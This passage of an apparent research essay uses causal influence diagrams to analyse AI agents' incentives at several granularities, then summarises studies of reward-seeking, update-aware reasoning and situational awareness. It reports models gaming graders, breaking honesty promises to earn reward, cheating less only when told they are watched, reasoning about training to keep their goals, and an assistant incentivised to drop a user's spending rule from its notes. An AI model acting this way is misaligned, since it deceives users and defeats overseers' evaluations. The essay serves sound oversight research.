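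| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that chooses one action for its immediate reward should always defect, because defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating whatever it did before. But an agent that chooses between two fixed policies does better by always cooperating, which earns 0 per round, than by always defecting, which earns −0.5 per round after the first. This holds even if the only utility is the reward in one late round. The policy affects that reward through both the previous action and the current one, so there is a control incentive on the previous action.

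The right diagram depends on how training selects behavior. If training adjusts each action using only that action's reward, it is reasonable to model each action as a separate decision. If it compares whole policies by their results, the policy should be the decision. Kenton and colleagues allow both by representing policies as mechanism variables, and they show how a long learning process can be represented by a one-step diagram.

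Their example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks an option X and receives a reward U. They draw two rounds, X₁ → U₁ and X₂ → U₂, and give each variable a mechanism. The policy in the second round depends on the option and reward in the first, because the algorithm learns from them. They then simplify the graph in two stages:

1. They omit X₁ and U₁. The path from the first reward's mechanism through U₁ to the second policy becomes a direct arrow.
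2. They merge the two policies into one node and the two reward mechanisms into another. Observing a merged node means observing its second-round version, while intervening on it means changing both rounds, because the algorithm, like the mouse on the ice, can adapt only to a change that it has had a chance to learn from.

This leaves a graph in which the mechanism of U affects the policy for X. That arrow is terminal, so the algorithm labels X as a decision and U as a utility, and the game graph is X → U.

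The simplification depends on the first choice affecting the second reward only through learning. Suppose instead that using an option once wears it out, so that an arrow runs from X₁ to U₂. Omitting X₁ would leave an arrow from the first policy directly to U₂, and after the merge the policy would affect U without going through X. A mechanized graph can't contain this arrow, because each ordinary variable can have only one mechanism as a parent. A recommender that changes its users' opinions has the same problem, so its modeler can't reduce the process to one round in this way.

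### When an outer training loop restores the incentive

Krueger and colleagues used their game to test whether rewarding only the current step makes a system short-sighted. They trained agents with a method that ignored all later rewards, and these agents almost always learned to defect, as intended.

The experiment then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. It periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards were unchanged and each agent's own training was still short-sighted. Agents that had happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier actions, so the outer loop copied them.

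This happened more often when the outer loop intervened more frequently. Agents sometimes cooperated even when it intervened after every step, so a longer horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also exploited a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time, so it tends to have a higher reward.

The same correlation can bias a method with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly gets −0.5 after defecting and 0 after cooperating. In three of five runs, Q-learning that ignored future rewards kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. So a one-step objective doesn't guarantee one-step behavior if the learning method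 attributes to an action rewards that are due to the circumstances in which it usually occurs.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict clicks. They built the simulation so that recommendations changed users' interests and affected which users came back. Adding an outer loop of 20 recommenders made the predictions more accurate, but users' interests changed faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more change at the same accuracy.

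Moving each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step was meant to remove the incentive, because another agent then received the benefit of its earlier actions. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game, but up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative with ten agents and an outer loop that acted after every step. The method did not work well for the recommender.

The same risk applies to MONA. Suppose a company trains 20 agents with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total reward over whole episodes. Theorem 3.1 still describes each agent's training, but this selection favors any agent whose earlier actions happen to increase its later rewards. An analyst would need to add a decision node for the selection, with total episode reward as its utility.

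## Drawing the boundary of a deployed language model agent

To model a personal assistant built on a language model, one has to choose the nodes, the step and the decision-maker together. Suppose the assistant reads its user's mail, makes purchases and keeps notes that it can read in later sessions. Its developers have stopped training the underlying model, so its weights stay fixed. The user rates its work. An overseer wants to know whether the assistant has an incentive to influence the user's trust, its own notes or the instructions it receives later.

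### Three diagrams of one assistant

The first diagram has one decision per message, where a message can also be a command to a tool such as a shopping site. It has these arrows:

- What the user wants affects the current instruction, the notes from earlier sessions and the user's rating of the message.
- The instruction, the notes and the mail that the assistant has just read are observations, so each has an arrow into the decision. The mail also affects the rating, because it helps determine which reply is right.
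- The message affects the rating, the user's trust afterwards and the notes that the assistant leaves. Trust affects the next instruction.

The rating of this one message is the only utility node.

The second diagram has one decision per task, such as replacing a broken printer. The decision is now a rule for handling the whole task, which the assistant "chooses" with only the first instruction and the old notes available. The main path is handling → trust → approval → purchase → rating, where approval is the user's later instruction to go ahead or keep looking. Handling also affects the purchase directly, and it affects the notes the assistant saves for future tasks. The utility is the rating of this task.

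In the third diagram, the decision is a policy for the whole deployment, and each task's rating is a utility node. With two tasks, the notes from the first affect the second purchase and so the second rating. The user's trust after the first task affects how much freedom they give the assistant in the second, which also affects the second purchase and rating.

| Does the diagram admit a control incentive on this variable? | One decision per message | One per task | One per deployment |
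|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after the first message | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later instructions in the same task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notes saved for later tasks | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions for later tasks | No | No | Yes |

The first "No" assumes that the user rates a message on its content alone. If a flattering message raises trust before the user rates it, the diagram needs an arrow from trust to the rating, and the incentive appears even with one decision per message.

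Larger steps can also hide how the assistant responds to what it reads. The per-message diagram admits a response incentive on the mail, and therefore on whatever a stranger writes in it. In the per-task diagram, the assistant reads the mail after the decision, so the mail has an arrow to the purchase but none to the decision. The test therefore rules out a response incentive. The assistant still reacts to the mail, but only by following the rule it chose at the start. An overseer who worries about strangers hiding instructions in emails should use the per-message diagram.

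In an invented example, the user has told the assistant to ask before spending more than $50, and the assistant can save this rule in its notes or leave it out. The user rates the first task 0.8 either way. In the second task, an assistant with the rule interrupts the user to ask and gets 0.7, while one without it buys at once and gets 0.9 from a user who hasn't yet seen the bill. Leaving the rule out therefore yields 1.7 over the deployment, and saving it yields 1.5. If the assistant kept to its best policy but the notes contained the rule anyway, the total would fall to 1.5, so there is a control incentive on the notes. If only the first task counted, the assistant would be indifferent between saving the rule and leaving it out.

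The right diagram for the training objective again depends on what the developers rewarded. The first diagram suits a method like MONA if each message is a step, the second suits ordinary reinforcement learning on whole tasks, and the third suits a company that chooses between versions by their ratings over a month.

### The model, its memory, a team or the training process

The three diagrams don't specify what the decision node represents. If it represents the model alone, the notes are part of the model's environment, and we can ask whether the model gains by changing them. If it represents the model together with its tools and memory, the notes are part of the decision-maker. Saving a note is then more like remembering than acting on the world, and a user who edits the file changes the agent rather than its environment. The diagram also has no node for the notes on which to test for an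 incentive.

For oversight, it is usually better to leave the memory outside the agent. A file of notes satisfies the rule about interventions unusually well because anyone with access can read it and rewrite it exactly, which they can't do with trust. But the memory needs its own node, because merging it with the user's actual wishes would make the assistant appear to observe them.

The assistant might also consist of three models, one that reads mail, one that buys things and one that maintains the notes. If they share the final rating as their utility, the discovery algorithm of Kenton and colleagues assigns their decisions to a single agent. This can be misleading, because agents with a shared utility can get stuck in a combination of policies that a single decision-maker would abandon. For example, the mail-reading model may never mark offers as urgent because the buying model ignores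 such marks.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that sufficient recall might help tell such agents apart. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows between the mechanisms of its own decisions form no cycle. The reader's best rule depends on the buyer's rule and vice versa, so treating them as one agent creates a cycle, and that agent would lack sufficient recall. Kenton and colleagues propose this for future work, so a modeler who uses it now would be relying on a plausible hint.

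The remaining candidate is the model together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues count this combination as an agent, although they generally don't count a frozen policy as one. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

### A frozen model that adapts

Language models are hard to classify under this account because they can change their behavior during a session while their weights stay the same. Compare three systems with frozen weights, of which only the first is clearly not an agent. The first was trained in a world where the cheese was always on the left, and it goes left even after someone moves the cheese. The second had the same training but learned to go towards cheese it can see, so it turns right when the cheese is moved there. The third is a language model acting in a simulated world. When someone lowers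 the strength of gravity, the model detects that things fall more slowly, infers the cause, and moves differently.

A defender of the original account can reply that the language model doesn't adapt, because it follows one fixed rule that maps everything it has read so far to what it does next. But one could equally define the policy as the rule the model follows after its first 20 messages, and that rule does depend on what happened in those messages. Here too, whether the model adapts depends on how one defines its policy. With the second policy, the mechanism behind the decision is the model's learning from the text in its context, and the frozen model can count as an agent under the same definition that seemed to exclude it.

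This question can be tested by experiment, so it should not be settled by definition. Suppose a shop that used to deliver on time starts delivering late. An experimenter can check whether the assistant switches shops after a few late parcels, and whether it still switches when the user doesn't mind waiting. If it switches only when delays matter to the user, it is adapting for the sake of the result. An assistant that forgets everything between sessions will have to learn about the shop again each time, but with a memory file it can keep what it learned.

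The choice of decision-maker is therefore partly a choice of how long the system has to adapt:

| Decision-maker | What can adapt after release | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The model, one message at a time | Nothing, because the rule from context to message is fixed | How does it respond to a suspicious email? |
| The model over a session | Its later choices, given what it has read | Will it work around a user who keeps refusing? |
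| The model with its tools and memory | Its notes, and any behavior that depends on them | Will its behavior drift over several months? |
| A team of models | How each member responds to the others | Could the team get stuck in a bad habit? |
| The model with its training process | The weights of the next version | What behavior does the reward favor? |

### What training rewards and what the model pursues

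A diagram of the training process has the reward as its utility node. The trained model may pursue something else that earned a high reward during training, so the reward can be the wrong utility node for a diagram of the model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) treats the link between the training objective and the trained model as something to measure, and introduces a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common.

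The model may pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues its grader's approval and one that aims to follow its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. More training on the same kind of task doesn't separate them, since both earn full reward.

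The method gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy reads synthetic articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy reads documents with the preferences reversed. The coding experiments used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the model can't simply imitate described behavior. Each copy learns that the grader and users disagree because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users shared it. Training the beliefs in, instead of stating them in the prompt, makes the model less likely to disbelieve them or recognize a test.

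If R is the rate at which a model does what the grader supposedly prefers in the first copy's documents, the measure is

logit R(first copy) − logit R(second copy),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). As a check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

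They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards completion" | Broke it when the grader "rewards honesty" | Difference in logits (from the rounded rates) |
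|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The two late copies of o3 faced the same task, so an ordinary diagram of the episode would have the same nodes and arrows for both. They differed in a belief stored in their weights. To represent that difference, the modeler has to add a node for the model's belief about what the grader rewards, or treat the belief as part of the decision's mechanism. Højmark and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the kinds of task they tested, and a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when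 it buys a printer. The copies also had no safety training, which is another reason not to assume that a released assistant would behave this way.

Whether the diagram can end with the episode depends on why the model seeks approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seekers, which seek it for its own sake, from instrumental ones, which seek it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to their weights. Their experiment doesn't separate the two.

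| What the model pursues | Where the utility node belongs | Can the diagram end with the episode? |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | The result for the user | Only if the result is settled by then |
| Approval for its own sake | The grader's judgment | Yes, if the grader has judged by then |
| Approval as protection for another goal | Something after training or release | No |

### Reasoning about later training

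There is some direct evidence of models reasoning about what happens after an episode ends. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions would affect later training. For instance, it reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely, and it factored this into its decision. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, noticed this while reading transcripts from standard evaluations. They had not tried to elicit it, and the test environments mentioned neither training nor future models.

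Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals afterward. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

In the assistant's diagram, this reasoning concerns a path from the message through a training update to the behavior of a later model. A diagram that ends with the episode omits this path, so it rules out any incentive to influence the later model. That conclusion is correct for an objective that rewards only the episode, but it may be wrong for the goal the model is actually pursuing. The transcripts are a reason to include the longer path, though they don't establish how often it changes an action.

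OpenAI reports a wider range of cases in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*. During reinforcement learning, the model sometimes avoided behavior that training could reinforce, added warnings with training in mind, or asked for its outputs to be left out of training. It also sometimes considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. A variable can therefore appear in a model's reasoning without affecting its decision. To test for an effect, an experimenter would have to change the model's beliefs about later training and compare its actions, much as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders.

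A model can also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI, which calls this kind of reasoning metagaming, describes how a model might correctly recognize an alignment evaluation but wrongly conclude that it should always follow instructions, even dangerous ones. The real scoring rule would not reliably predict this model's behavior. By the end of one capabilities-focused training run, the reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that the researchers couldn't easily tell whether the model thought it was in training.

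One line of text about testing can change how an agent behaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, in an environment designed to tempt models to cheat. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was told that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, its rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 to 53 per cent). The experiment used only one environment, chosen because an earlier experiment had made it look informative. The line contained no information about how to do the task, so in a diagram with only the task's own variables, the model would have no reason to respond to it. The modeler could add a node for whether someone is watching, with arrows to the decision and to the consequences of cheating. This node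 fits inside the episode, so the result doesn't by itself require a diagram that extends beyond the episode.

### How reliably models pursue a goal

A model may respond unexpectedly because it got distracted rather than because it has a hidden goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always succeeded. But when they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

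In a diagram of that task, the key's position is a nonrequisite observation, since it has no effect on reaching the goal. The model responded to it anyway, perhaps because it valued keys or because it had learned that keys in such puzzles are usually useful. Arghal and colleagues argue that behavior alone can't determine what an agent pursues. They also examined the model's activations and recovered from them a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves. Nothing in their results points to goals beyond the episode. An action that the episode's reward doesn't explain is therefore not enough reason to extend the diagram.

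The size of the step affects how goal-directed a model appears. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 16 cm, and it actually averages 15.6 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.6. The researchers estimated each model's abilities by testing the parts of a task separately, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they measured the blocks less carefully when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Encouraging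 prompts helped only somewhat.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are little evidence about current assistants, but the problem they illustrate still matters when choosing the step. An analyst who tested the assistant's price comparisons one at a time might find it diligent, then wrongly assume it would be as careful in the middle of a long task. These tests, too, ended with the task, so they can't show whether a model has goals about what happens afterwards.

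### Comparing two diagrams

An overseer can't draw every possible diagram of an assistant, but comparing two is often enough to find the assumption that matters:

1. State the question, including whether it is about the training objective or the trained model.
2. Draw the system at two granularities, such as one decision per task and one per deployment.
3. Run the same incentive test on both and note where the verdicts differ.
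4. Turn one diagram into the other, one change at a time, until the verdict changes. The node involved in that change is the one to investigate.

Suppose the overseer wants to know whether the training objective gives the assistant a reason to leave the spending rule out of its notes. The per-deployment diagram admits a control incentive on the notes, but the per-task diagram does not. To find out why, the overseer starts with the per-task diagram and adds the second task, with its rating as a chance node. The diagram still admits no control incentive on the notes. It admits one when the overseer turns that rating into a utility node, so the overseer needs to know whether the developers ever trained or selected the assistant on ratings from more than one task.

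If they didn't, the objective gives no such reason, but the trained model might still care about later tasks. To check, the overseer could lead some copies of the assistant to believe that their notes will be kept and others that their notes will be deleted, then compare what they write. Copies that expect deletion might just write less, so the evidence to look for is whether copies omit the spending rule more often when they expect to use their notes again.
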